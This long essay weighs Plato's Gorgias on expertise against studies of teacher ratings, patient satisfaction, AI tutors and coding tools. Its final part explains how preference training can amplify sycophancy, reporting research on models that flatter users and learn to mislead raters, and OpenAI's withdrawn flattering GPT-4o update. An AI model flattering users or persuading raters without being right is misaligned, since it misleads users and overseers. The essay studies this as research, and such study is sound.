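Cross-examination is better at exposing impostors than at finding experts, because a quack can memorise a consistent story. It can also be unfair to a good doctor who gets flustered.

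### Pericles and the herdsman

Socrates applies the results test to Pericles, the greatest of the statesmen Callicles admires (515c–517a). He first mentions a rumour that Pericles made the Athenians idle, cowardly, talkative and greedy by introducing public fees. Callicles replies that he must have heard this from people with battered ears, meaning admirers of Sparta who had taken up boxing. In Plato's text Socrates then drops the rumour and argues from events they both know about:

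1. A good statesman makes the citizens better.
2. Better people are more just, and just people are gentle.
3. When Pericles' career began, the Athenians passed no shameful sentence on him.
4. At the end of his life they convicted him of embezzlement and nearly condemned him to death.
5. So they became wilder in his care, and therefore more unjust.
6. So Pericles was not a good statesman.

Socrates compares Pericles to a herdsman who takes over tame animals and leaves them kicking and biting. The Athenians also expelled Cimon and Themistocles, and sentenced Miltiades to be thrown into a pit. Socrates says that good charioteers do not stay in the chariot in their first race and then fall out after they have trained their horses.

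Socrates treats the Athenians' conviction of Pericles as a symptom of the state they were in, as a doctor might treat a patient's raving. He isn't relying on their opinion of Pericles, so he can use the conviction as evidence even if a crowd's disapproval is as worthless as its approval.

Still, the conviction is weak evidence that Pericles made the Athenians wilder. It was just if he had stolen the money, and Socrates never says whether he had. The trial also took place during a war with Sparta and a plague, which could have made even the gentlest people savage. According to the historian Thucydides, the Athenians soon elected Pericles general again, which doesn't fit Socrates' comparison of them to horses that have started kicking. To learn how Pericles affected the citizens, we would have to compare them with Athenians who had lived through the same years without him.

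Socrates knows that people blame the wrong man for their troubles, as the overfed customers of Thearion and Mithaecus do. He says the old statesmen stuffed the city with harbours, walls and tribute, and that when the illness comes, the citizens will turn on Callicles and Alcibiades and go on praising Pericles (519a). He grants that the old statesmen were better than their successors at getting the city what it wanted. If the harm appears so late, though, the Athenians' behaviour during Pericles' lifetime is not much of a guide to what he did to them.

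Socrates then claims that no city ever unjustly ruins its own leader (519b–c). He compares leaders who complain of such treatment to sophists who profess to teach virtue and then accuse their pupils of not paying. He contrasts the sophists with a running coach, whose pupil may learn to run fast and still cheat him, because speed does not make people honest. But someone who could remove injustice from his pupils could safely teach them for nothing.

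This is a good point about people who claim to teach justice, because if a pupil is ungrateful, their teaching has failed. It does not apply to other experts, since a doctor may have perfectly cured a patient who refuses to pay his bill.

### Socrates fails his own test

The Athenians executed Socrates after he spent much of his life urging them to care for their souls. If their treatment of Pericles shows that he was no true statesman, their treatment of Socrates seems to show that Socrates wasn't one either. According to Shaw, this objection goes back at least to Aelius Aristides, the ancient defender of oratory. Plato surely expected it, since Socrates predicts his own conviction only a few pages after he condemns Pericles.

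In Socrates' defence, he stayed out of public office as far as he could, so nobody had put the citizens in his charge. But he talked to anyone who was willing, young or old, citizen or foreigner, and became poor by doing it. One could also defend him by blaming the people who had corrupted the Athenians before he reached them, since even the best carpenter cannot build a house while others rot her timber and pull down her walls. Shaw replies that Pericles could have made the same excuse, and that accepting it from only one of them would be a double standard.

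Shaw would rather accept the conclusion that Socrates lacks the political expertise. Socrates says that he is one of the few who "attempt" it (521d), and the Greek verb, *epicheirein*, can mean either trying to do something or actually practising it. He also uses the verb of people who senselessly take up public medicine before they have cured anyone, and they are clearly not experts. Shaw says that someone who keeps trying to make furniture does some carpentry without being a carpenter.

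The scholar Gregory Vlastos read the passage differently. Socrates compares himself to a doctor, and doctors have expertise, so Vlastos inferred that Socrates claims expertise too. Shaw answers that the comparison requires less. Socrates and the doctor both cause pain for someone's good, face accusers who give pleasure, and are tried by judges who cannot see the benefit. All this could be true of someone who was trying to heal but lacked the expertise.

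Shaw's reading also avoids a contradiction. Socrates has said that people will never unjustly harm someone who has made them just. If he claimed that he could make people just, he could hardly predict that the Athenians would unjustly put him to death.

Shaw is probably right about what Socrates claims for himself. But Socrates' trial is poor evidence, not much better than the trial of Pericles, because most of the five hundred jurors had never been his pupils. The people who spent years with him are better evidence. Alcibiades and Critias count heavily against him, while Plato, who presumably thought Socrates had made him a better man, counts in his favour.

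### The diner and the flute player

Aristotle has more confidence in ordinary judges. In the *Politics* (III.11) he considers the objection that only a doctor can judge whether another doctor has treated a patient correctly, and that the public is therefore unfit to elect officials or examine their conduct. He replies that an educated person who has studied medicine without practising it can judge too. He also thinks that a crowd may judge better than an expert, just as a dinner many people contribute to can be better than one provided by a single person.

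Combining opinions improves a judgement when people make different mistakes, because some of the mistakes cancel out. It would not help the doctor on trial, because the children judging him all make the same mistake, so a larger group of them would still convict him.

Aristotle also replies that the maker is not always the best judge of his work. A householder judges a house better than its builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a diner judges a feast better than the cook.

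In the tenth book of the *Republic*, Plato also makes the user the judge (601c–602a). A painter can paint reins and a bit without knowing what makes them good. Socrates says that even their makers do not know this, and only the horseman does. Similarly, a flute player tells the flute-maker which instruments play well, and the maker believes him. The excellence of a tool lies in its use, so the person who uses it most knows most about it. This knowledge comes from experience, which Socrates thought inadequate in a cook. Shorey's notes to the translation quote a contrary remark by the poet Coleridge, that a groom knows more about horses than his master.

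The flute player, the horseman and the pilot have spent years learning to use their equipment. They are experts in one skill who give orders to experts in another, and a beginner who tried the same flute would have nothing useful to tell its maker. Only the householder and the diner resemble ordinary members of the public. The diner needs no training to judge whether he enjoyed his dinner, and Socrates would not dispute his verdict. But he would be no better than the children at judging whether the dinner was good for him.

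An untrained user is a good judge, then, when he knows what he wants the thing for and using it soon shows whether it works. He can judge shoes, chairs and most dinners this way. He can judge only part of a house, because he will notice a leaking roof in the first storm but may not find out about weak foundations for thirty years.

People cannot judge the quality of some goods even after using them. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni give the example of having one's appendix out. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so he can tell whether the surgeon was polite and the scar is neat, but not whether he needed the operation.

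### When experts disagree

The fathers in the *Laches* could not judge fighting in armour for themselves, and the two generals disagreed. The philosopher Alvin Goldman discusses this situation in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He considers five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments the two experts give for their views and against each other's;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
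- what qualified people think of their competence, including any credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their past record.

A novice usually cannot check the premises of two rival experts, but he may notice that one answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise. But quick, smooth answers may come from skill in debate, as Goldman admits, and Gorgias could have given them on any topic.

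Goldman treats numbers more carefully than Socrates, who simply prefers knowledge. Additional supporters count if they have some independent ability to tell whether the claim is true. If a guru's disciples believe whatever he says, the thousandth disciple adds nothing, because he would have agreed anyway. Socrates was right not to give the fathers his casting vote, since he knew nothing about the subject. But if five doctors had examined a patient separately and four of them agreed, it would be foolish to ignore that majority.

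Goldman thinks the past record may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. This also answers the argument in the *Charmides*. Hardly anyone can predict whether there will be an eclipse over a certain town on a certain day in the next century, but everyone in the town can look up on that day. We can therefore learn that astronomers are reliable without understanding their calculations. Socrates' demand for cured patients works the same way. His statesman is harder to assess, because nobody can observe on a particular day whether the citizens' souls have improved.

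When there is no record to consult, a layperson can at least ask whether the practitioner has had the chance to learn. An outsider can often find out whether Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, regular cues and adequate feedback, are met. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman contrasts anaesthetists, who quickly see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who seldom hear about what they missed. Psychotherapists see at once how a patient reacts to a remark, but they rarely find out how he is doing years later. So after thirty years a therapist may be very good at sensing what will upset a patient but no better than a beginner at predicting whether the patient will recover.

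The same two conditions help explain why a diner can judge flavour but not nutrition. But meeting both shows only that a person could have learned, because some people ignore feedback for their whole careers.

### Choosing someone to treat a bad back

Marta has had a bad back for six weeks, knows no anatomy and can afford only one practitioner. Peter offers massage and heat, and nearly all of his three hundred reviewers are delighted. Helen prescribes exercises, some of which hurt, and several of her forty reviewers call her brusque.

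Most of Peter's patients wrote their reviews on the day he treated them. The reviews are good evidence that his massages are pleasant, but the patients could not yet know whether their backs would stay better. Marta should not count the complaints in Helen's favour either, because an incompetent therapist would also hurt people.

Both practitioners have diplomas, and Marta doesn't know which school is better. Peter tells her that her pelvis is out of line. She can't check this, but she can ask how often he finds it in other people. He says nearly everyone's pelvis is out of line, so that doesn't explain why her back hurts and her sister's doesn't.

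She asks both of them what happens to their patients afterwards. Peter has practised for twenty years and assumes that people who stop coming have recovered. He may be sincere, but some of them probably gave up on him, and he has had no way of finding out which. Helen writes to her patients after six months. Of the last eighty, fifty replied, and forty were back to normal.

Forty of the fifty people who replied had recovered, which is 80 per cent, but the true figure would be 50 per cent if none of the thirty who didn't reply had recovered. Helen also can't say how many of the forty would have recovered without treatment, as many people with bad backs do. Her figures are evidence that she is trying to find out whether she helps people, but not that she helps them.

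So Marta asks her family doctor, who sees patients of both practitioners months after treatment and earns nothing by recommending either. He prefers Helen. He is one person against three hundred reviewers, but they haven't seen how both practitioners' patients are doing months later.

Finally, Marta asks each of them what would show that the treatment had failed. Peter recommends a visit every month whether or not her back hurts. Helen says that if Marta still can't walk for half an hour after eight weeks, the exercises aren't working and she should see a specialist.

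Marta chooses to see Helen for eight weeks. If her back is better by then, she still won't know whether the exercises helped, but if it isn't, she will know to stop. Meanwhile, she can save up for one of Peter's massages, as long as she goes because she enjoys them.

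## Studies that measured approval and benefit separately

Marta had to guess which practitioner would help her back, because the reviews recorded only what patients thought, and nobody had compared how similar patients fared with each. Researchers can sometimes learn both by asking people what they thought of a service and then measuring what it did for them. They have done this for teaching, medicine and, more recently, AI assistants. Socrates expected the jury of children to prefer the cook, who did them no good. People made a similar mistake in some of these studies, but in several good trials they preferred whatever helped them more.

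### Student ratings and exam results

Nearly every college in North America asks students to rate their teachers, and many use the ratings to decide whom to promote. Researchers usually check the ratings in large courses where several teachers teach separate classes and all the students take the same final exam. They test whether the classes that rated their teacher higher also scored higher. They report the result as a correlation, which is 1 if ratings and scores rise together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. In 1981 Peter Cohen combined the available studies and reported a correlation of 0.43. For decades, researchers cited his work as evidence that students can recognise good teaching.

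Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, combined 97 of these comparisons in a standard way and got a correlation of 0.23. Most of the studies covered ten classes or fewer, and some only five. With so few classes, chance alone often produces a large correlation, and journals are more likely to publish a large one. Some of the small studies reported correlations around 0.9, while a study of 190 classes found 0.04. After Uttl and colleagues corrected for this bias from small studies, the estimate fell to 0.12. It fell to about zero when they used only the 34 studies that had allowed for how able or well prepared the students were beforehand.

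The main weakness of these studies is that students mostly chose their own classes, so a popular teacher may have attracted better or worse students than a colleague. Uttl and colleagues conclude that students do not learn more from highly rated teachers. Their figures rule out the strong link Cohen reported, but a weak link in either direction is still possible. Teachers who share a syllabus may also differ so little in how much they teach that even shrewd students couldn't rank them.

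The United States Air Force Academy randomly assigns students to teachers in its core courses, and everyone in a course sits the same exam. In mathematics, each teacher marks one question for all the students, so a lenient teacher can do little to raise his own class's marks. Students must also take later courses that build on calculus, even if they had a bad calculus teacher and plan to study the humanities. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, could therefore measure what teachers had done for students who had moved on to other courses. They had records of 10,534 students and 421 teachers from 2000 to 2007, but their main results concern introductory calculus.

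Teachers' ratings correlated positively with their students' results in calculus (0.36) and negatively with those students' results in later courses (−0.31). The teacher whose students did worst in the later courses ranked sixth in the ratings and seventh by calculus results. So the ratings reflected more than charm. Students could tell to some extent which teachers were getting them through the exam, but not which were preparing them for the later courses.

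Students of less experienced teachers did better in calculus and worse afterwards, and Carrell and West can only speculate about why. All the teachers saw the exam in advance, so perhaps the newer ones kept closely to what it covered while the experienced ones taught more broadly. If so, teachers could raise scores without teaching anything that lasted, and people who judged learning by those scores were misled, much as doctors were when they judged health by a steady heartbeat.

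The differences between teachers were small. A student whose exam score is one standard deviation above average does better than about 84 per cent of the others. Having a calculus teacher one standard deviation better than average raised a student's results by a twentieth of a standard deviation.

The evidence that popular teachers do lasting harm is also weaker than it looks. When Carrell and West ranked the teachers by current and by later results, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.68. But the estimates from their main model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, which they could not distinguish from zero. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered all subjects, they made only the weaker, safer claim that ratings were poor predictors of later results.

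### The feeling of learning

Students may feel that they have learned a lot from a clear lecture. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared this feeling with actual learning among 149 Harvard physics students. They randomly split the students into two groups for two classes. In the class on static equilibrium, one group listened to a polished lecture, while the other tried to solve the same problems together before the teacher explained them. The groups swapped methods for the class on fluids.

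Both groups received the same handouts, slides and solutions. After each class the students said how much they felt they had learned, then took a twelve-question test written by an author who had not seen the teaching materials.

The students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes, enough to put the average student ahead of about two-thirds of those who had heard the lecture. Yet their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. They also thought the lectures were better teaching and were more inclined to want all their physics classes taught as lectures.

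Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed seventeen of the students. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed, and fourteen mentioned frustration and confusion. The researchers think students took the smoothness of the lecture as a sign that they were learning, and their own struggles as a sign that they were not. Students who already knew more physics judged their own learning somewhat more accurately, which supports Socrates' view that judging who is good at a subject requires some knowledge of it.

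The test came straight after the class, so nobody knows how much the students remembered a month later. The study also compared two ways of teaching, so it does not show that the students who felt they had learned the most had learned the least.

Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, ran a very similar trial with 146 medical students in Houston, using the Harvard questions about the feeling of learning. Students again scored higher after the active session, by 0.27 standard deviations. But they also felt that they had learned more, by 0.56 standard deviations, whereas the Harvard students had felt that they learned less by the same amount.

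The Houston sessions were probably less uncomfortable. Students discussed a multiple-choice question for a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer, whereas the Harvard students had to work through problems they did not know how to solve. The medical students had also done some team-based learning the year before. This is only a guess, because neither trial varied the discomfort to test its effect.

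Even in Houston, the feeling of learning was not a very good guide. After the active session, the half of the class with better grades scored only 0.05 standard deviations higher, which could easily be chance, but their feeling of learning was nearly half a standard deviation higher. The Houston test, like the Harvard one, came immediately after the teaching and covered only two sessions.

Other studies also give mixed results. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5 per cent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 per cent in classes with little. The classes may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that group activity caused the difference. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes*, Allen and Baughman (2016) had some students take part in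 an experiment and analyse their own data, while others analysed ready-made data. Students who took part had greater knowledge and confidence, but not greater satisfaction. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

### Satisfied patients

American health insurers survey patients about their doctors, and use the results partly to set bonuses. Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, investigated whether satisfied patients do better. They used a national survey of 51,946 adults who had visited a doctor in the past year. The patients scored their care out of ten and said how often their doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them. Fenton and colleagues then looked at the patients' treatment and spending in the following year and,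 for 36,428 of them, at death records over an average of almost four years.

The most satisfied quarter of patients spent 8.8 per cent more on health care than the least satisfied quarter. Their odds of a hospital stay were 12 per cent higher, and their risk of death was 26 per cent higher. These figures allow for differences in age, income, insurance, illness and earlier use of health care.

One possible explanation is that doctors, like Socrates' cook, please patients by giving them scans and drugs that they ask for but don't need, and that the side effects kill some of them. Fenton and colleagues take this explanation seriously and cite evidence that doctors whose pay depends more on satisfaction are more likely to order advanced scans for back pain. But they did not measure whether the extra treatment in their own study was unnecessary, and it is hard to believe that 9 per cent more spending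 could raise the risk of death by 26 per cent.

The link could instead come from confounding, in which a third factor affects both of the things being compared, so they go together even if neither causes the other. Serious illness is the obvious candidate. A woman with heart failure might see her doctor often, come to rely on him and rate him highly in the survey, and her illness also makes her more likely to die.

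Fenton and colleagues tried to remove this effect by adjusting for eight chronic diseases, earlier treatment and the patients' own ratings of their health. When they left out people with poor self-rated health and several chronic diseases, the extra risk of death rose to 44 per cent, though it should have fallen if those patients had produced the link.

But adjusting for how people rate their own health can itself create a misleading result. Fenton and colleagues acknowledge that some people may tend to be satisfied whatever their doctors do. Such people may also be optimistic about their own health. The most satisfied patients were about six years older on average than the least satisfied, yet more of them called their health excellent.

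Suppose a thousand patients are cheerful and satisfied, and another thousand are gloomy and less satisfied. In each group, half are mildly ill, with a 2 per cent risk of death, and half are seriously ill, with a 6 per cent risk, so both groups have an overall risk of 4 per cent. All the cheerful patients say that their health is good, but the gloomy ones say so only if they are mildly ill. A researcher who compared patients with the same self-rated health would find that, among those who called their health good, 4 per cent of the cheerful patients died but only 2 per cent of the gloomy ones, although being satisfied had harmed nobody.

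Nothing proves that this happened in the survey, but leaving out people who rated their health as poor would not have prevented it. The estimate was also imprecise because only 1,396 people died, and the data were compatible with an extra risk of 5 to 53 per cent. Jerant, Fiscella and Fenton (2019), in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, mention both the small number of deaths and the criticism that the original study had not adjusted enough for illness.

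Doyle, Lennox and Bell reached a much more positive conclusion in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness* (2013). They reviewed 55 studies and found that a good experience usually went with safer care, better health and patients who followed medical advice. Such links greatly outnumbered findings of no link. But the reviewers counted results instead of combining them into one estimate, and most of the studies were observational, so confounding is a problem here too. For instance, people who recover may give their doctors high marks out of gratitude, even if they would have recovered anyway.

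Fenton and colleagues, like Doyle and his colleagues, asked about patients' experience of care and not only their satisfaction, so a difference in questions cannot explain why the two results conflict. Four of Fenton's five questions were about how doctors communicated with patients. Hays, in slides that defend patient surveys, points out that only patients can tell us whether a doctor explained things in a way they could understand. A clear explanation may also matter to a patient's health, since she is more likely to take a drug properly if she knows what it is for.

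Fenton's study is therefore a poor reason to avoid a doctor who listens. Doyle's review gives better grounds for choosing one, but it doesn't show that the doctor with the highest score will do a patient the most good.

### AI tutors, coding tools and a therapy chatbot

A pupil who asks a chatbot for help gets an answer at once, without looking stupid in front of anyone. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how this affects learning in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four sessions. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to use only their books and notes, or to also use one of two tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4. One tutor worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, while the other followed instructions from teachers and gave hints but not the answer.

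Pupils with the ordinary version scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than those with only books, and pupils with the hints scored 127 per cent higher. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Pupils who had practised with the ordinary version scored 17 per cent lower than those who had used only books, while the hints made no clear difference. Pupils who had used the ordinary version did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the hints thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

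All the pupils were at one school, and they took the exam right after the practice, so the trial cannot show what a year with either tutor would do. The ordinary version of the GPT-4 tutor also got about half the problems wrong. A newer model would make far fewer mistakes, but a tutor that always gave the right answer might leave pupils even less reason to work out the problems themselves.

Greg Kestin and Kelly Miller, two of the researchers on the Harvard lecture experiment, tested an AI tutor with three colleagues in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). They gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in an active class and another at home with a tutor built on GPT-4, in random order. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, typically in less time. They also felt more engaged and motivated, so the tutor increased both approval and benefit.

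The researchers gave this tutor solutions written in advance and told it to take students through them one step at a time, which made it very different from a chatbot that simply answers questions. Students could also work at their own pace and make mistakes in private. They may have liked the tutor partly because it spared them the awkwardness of an active class, which earlier Harvard students had liked less than a lecture. As in the earlier experiment, the researchers tested students on only two lessons, immediately afterwards.

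A more recent trial supports the warning from Turkey. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, and gave half of them an assistant based on GPT-4o. On a quiz afterwards, the group that had been given the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group averaged 67 per cent. Unlike the Turkish pupils, these programmers seem to have had some idea of the difference, because those who worked without AI also reported learning more. The trial was small and covered a single short task.

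Programmers were much worse at judging how AI affected their speed. METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, recruited sixteen experienced programmers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The programmers listed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they thought it had saved them 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer when they could use it.

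The sample was very small, and these programmers knew their projects so well that AI would help them less than it would help a newcomer. The tools have also improved since. METR began another trial in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes the problems with it. Programmers from the original group seemed to be about 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent faster, but both results were also compatible with no gain.

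METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit. Some programmers would not join a trial that might make them work without AI, and many participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. AI may have helped most on those missing tasks, so the programmers' enthusiasm for it may have biased the measurement. Given the follow-up, the slowdown is a poor guide to newer tools, but the earlier finding that programmers misjudged their own speed still stands.

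Therabot, a psychotherapy chatbot, had encouraging results for both benefit and approval in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), by Michael Heinz and colleagues. They built it by training the open models Falcon and Llama 2 on therapy conversations written for the purpose. They gave about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder four weeks with the chatbot and put the rest on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms of depression fell by 51 per cent on average, clearly more than on the waiting list. Users also rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

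The researchers measured both the bond and the symptoms by asking the users. Someone who has grown fond of a chatbot may describe her week more cheerfully, so her approval could affect the measure of benefit. People on a waiting list also know that they are getting no treatment, which may discourage them. Therabot probably did help, since the improvement was large, but we can't learn from the trial how well users would recognise a chatbot that was just as pleasant but useless.

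### Why people misjudge what helps them

The patient surveys and the Therabot trial do not separate approval from benefit well enough to settle whether one is a good guide to the other. The comparisons with random assignment and a separate measure of results are more useful:

| Service | What people thought | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Highly rated calculus teachers, first course | Liked them | Better results |
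| Highly rated calculus teachers, later courses | Liked them | Probably no better, perhaps worse |
| Active physics classes | Felt they learned less | Learned more |
| Active medical classes | Felt they learned more | Learned more |
| Maths tutor that gave answers | Noticed no harm | Lower exam scores |
| Maths tutor that gave hints | Thought they did better | No clear difference |
| AI tutor in physics | Felt more engaged | Learned more |
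| AI coding tools in early 2025 | Thought they were faster | Slower |

Delay explains the calculus ratings well, because students rated their teachers before taking the later courses and could not have known how well prepared they were. It does not explain the mistakes of the physics students or the programmers. The physics students took a test within minutes of saying how much they had learned, and the programmers could see when each task was finished.

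A programmer who finishes a task with AI can know how long it took, but not how long it would have taken without AI, because he does each task only once. Students likewise don't take the same class taught two different ways. So people can know a result without knowing the benefit, which depends on how that result compares with what would have happened otherwise. A diner has an easier job because he only has to say whether he enjoyed his dinner.

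A hidden comparison explains why people make mistakes, and discomfort helps to explain why those mistakes so often favour the easier option. The Harvard students took their struggle as a sign of failure. The programmers may have assumed that easier work was faster, and the Turkish pupils may have mistaken a page of solved problems for learning. However, the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial did not make this kind of mistake.

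When the more comfortable option is also the better one, people tend to approve of what benefits them. That seems to have happened in Houston and with the physics tutor, but it doesn't prove that those students were good judges. The stronger Houston students also liked the active session, though they learned almost nothing extra from it.

Deslauriers and colleagues tried to correct the mistake in a later physics course. Near the start of term, the instructor gave a twenty-minute talk on why active classes work even though students may feel that they don't. By the end of term, more than 65 per cent of the students said they had come to think better of active learning, and 75 per cent said the talk had helped. The study had no comparison group for the talk, so some students might have changed their minds without it.

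The instructor was persuading students to accept active learning, as Gorgias persuaded patients to accept his brother's surgery, but an enthusiast for a useless method could give the same talk. Deslauriers and colleagues also recommend an early exam, so that students can see for themselves how much they have learned. An exam is better evidence than a talk, but students would still need to compare their results with those of a lecture class to find out whether a lecture would have taught them more.

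## AI systems trained and ranked by human approval

Colleges use student ratings to decide which teachers to promote. Developers of AI assistants go further and use people's ratings to change how the assistant answers. If raters sometimes prefer a pleasing mistake to an unwelcome correction, this training can teach the assistant to make pleasing mistakes. AI researchers call the result sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, validate or praise users more than the facts or the users' interests warrant.

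### How a model learns from comparisons

Behind an assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developers first train it on an enormous quantity of writing, then on examples of good answers. After that they usually train it on human preferences, in three steps:

1. Raters read a question with two answers and choose the better answer.
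2. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. They adjust it until the answers that raters prefer tend to score higher.
3. Developers tune the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, without moving too far from the original model.

The second step commonly uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, then

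P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a larger gap brings it closer to certainty.

In the third step, the model gains from a high score and pays a penalty for departing from the original model. The best compromise between the two has an exact solution:

tuned probability is proportional to original probability × exp(r/β)

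Here β is the price of departing from the original, so a small β allows a large change.

### A small preference and a large effect

Suppose a man with ordinary back pain asks whether he is right to spend two weeks in bed, when he would probably do better to keep moving. A model can tell him so or warmly agree with his plan. The original model gives the pleasing wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, or at odds of 1 to 4.

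If raters choose the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, the formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or ln 1.5, about 0.41. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(ln 1.5/0.1), or about 58. The odds rise from 1:4 to about 14:1, so the tuned model gives the wrong answer 94 per cent of the time, although raters chose the right one 40 per cent of the time.

The effect is so large because dividing by 0.1 multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times over. That would be sensible if ten independent witnesses had each favoured the wrong answer by three to two, but here there is only one slight preference. The table shows how often the tuned model would give the wrong answer with other preferences and values of β.

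| Raters who choose the wrong answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 0.4% |
| 51% | 21% | 27% |
| 60% | 27% | 94% |

The top row shows that preference training can also work very well, since raters who are right only 60 per cent of the time can produce a model that is almost never wrong.

Real training is more complicated than this example, which allows only two answers and assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly and that tuning reaches the ideal solution. An actual reward model must predict how raters would judge answers they have never seen, so a preference for agreement on some questions can spread to others. Developers also combine several kinds of reward. The original odds matter too, because an answer that the model gave once in a million times would still be very rare after a 58-fold increase in its odds.

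*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives general conditions under which tuning by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases agreement with false beliefs. Gentle tuning increases agreement if answers that endorse the false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. When the tuning is strong, a few exceptional answers can matter more than the average.

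Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten flattering answers score 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 2. Corrections score higher on average, and tuning with β = 1 reduces the odds of flattery by 40 per cent. Heavier tuning, with β = 0.1, multiplies those odds by about 2,200 because the charming answers outweigh all the others. A developer who finds that a little tuning has made a model more honest therefore can't assume that more tuning will help.

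In their own experiments, Shapira and his colleagues found that reward gaps were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration they considered.

### Whether raters prefer agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, provided much of the early evidence. It reported sycophancy in five leading assistants and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, then showed that training could make raters worse at judging a model's answers. Raters had a few minutes to check answers about a long text or solutions to programming problems. After training, the model convinced them more often without being right more often. Evidently, raters can be misled by arguments that are hard to check, not only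 by flattery.

These studies used models that are now old. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, give a more detailed and less alarming picture. They used an AI grader to measure how far each answer agreed with the user, in more than 60,000 comparisons from three collections. In two of the collections, when one answer agreed with the user more than the other did, raters chose it about 59 per cent of the time. This is close to the figure in the example of the man with back pain, but here the answer that agreed more was often the correct one. The preference was often largest where the user was right, and a rater who favours an answer because it confirms a true belief is rating correctly.

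The three collections differed most when users made false claims about morals or relationships. The more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage among voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website, but only a 3-point advantage among crowdworkers. In the third collection, Community Alignment, which gathered diverse views from five countries, the more agreeable answer had a 2-point disadvantage. The Arena voters were real users, so perhaps they were less willing to hear that they were wrong, but the collections differ in too many ways to be sure.

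*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because people comparing answers will always mistake agreement for quality. It is right that adding more raters with the same bias won't remove that bias from the reward. But Community Alignment suggests that the choice of raters and instructions can make a large difference.

Developers may struggle to notice a bias that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who work under the same conditions may make the same mistakes, so checking whether they agree won't reveal the problem. Socrates' jury of children would have passed that check, because they would all have preferred the cook to the doctor.

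### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that this reward and other changes, involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Those other changes had each looked beneficial alone. This is the company's early assessment, and OpenAI does not report an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data.

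Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally looked good, and gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' approval, a decision it later called wrong.

The testers' doubts turned out to be right, but they were hard to act on because the testers, unlike Socrates' ideal doctor, could not explain exactly what was wrong. They also had less popular support than their opponents, as did the doctor Socrates imagines on trial before children. A company cannot cancel every launch because something feels off, so OpenAI's promise to add tests for sycophancy is more useful than its promise to listen more closely to testers.

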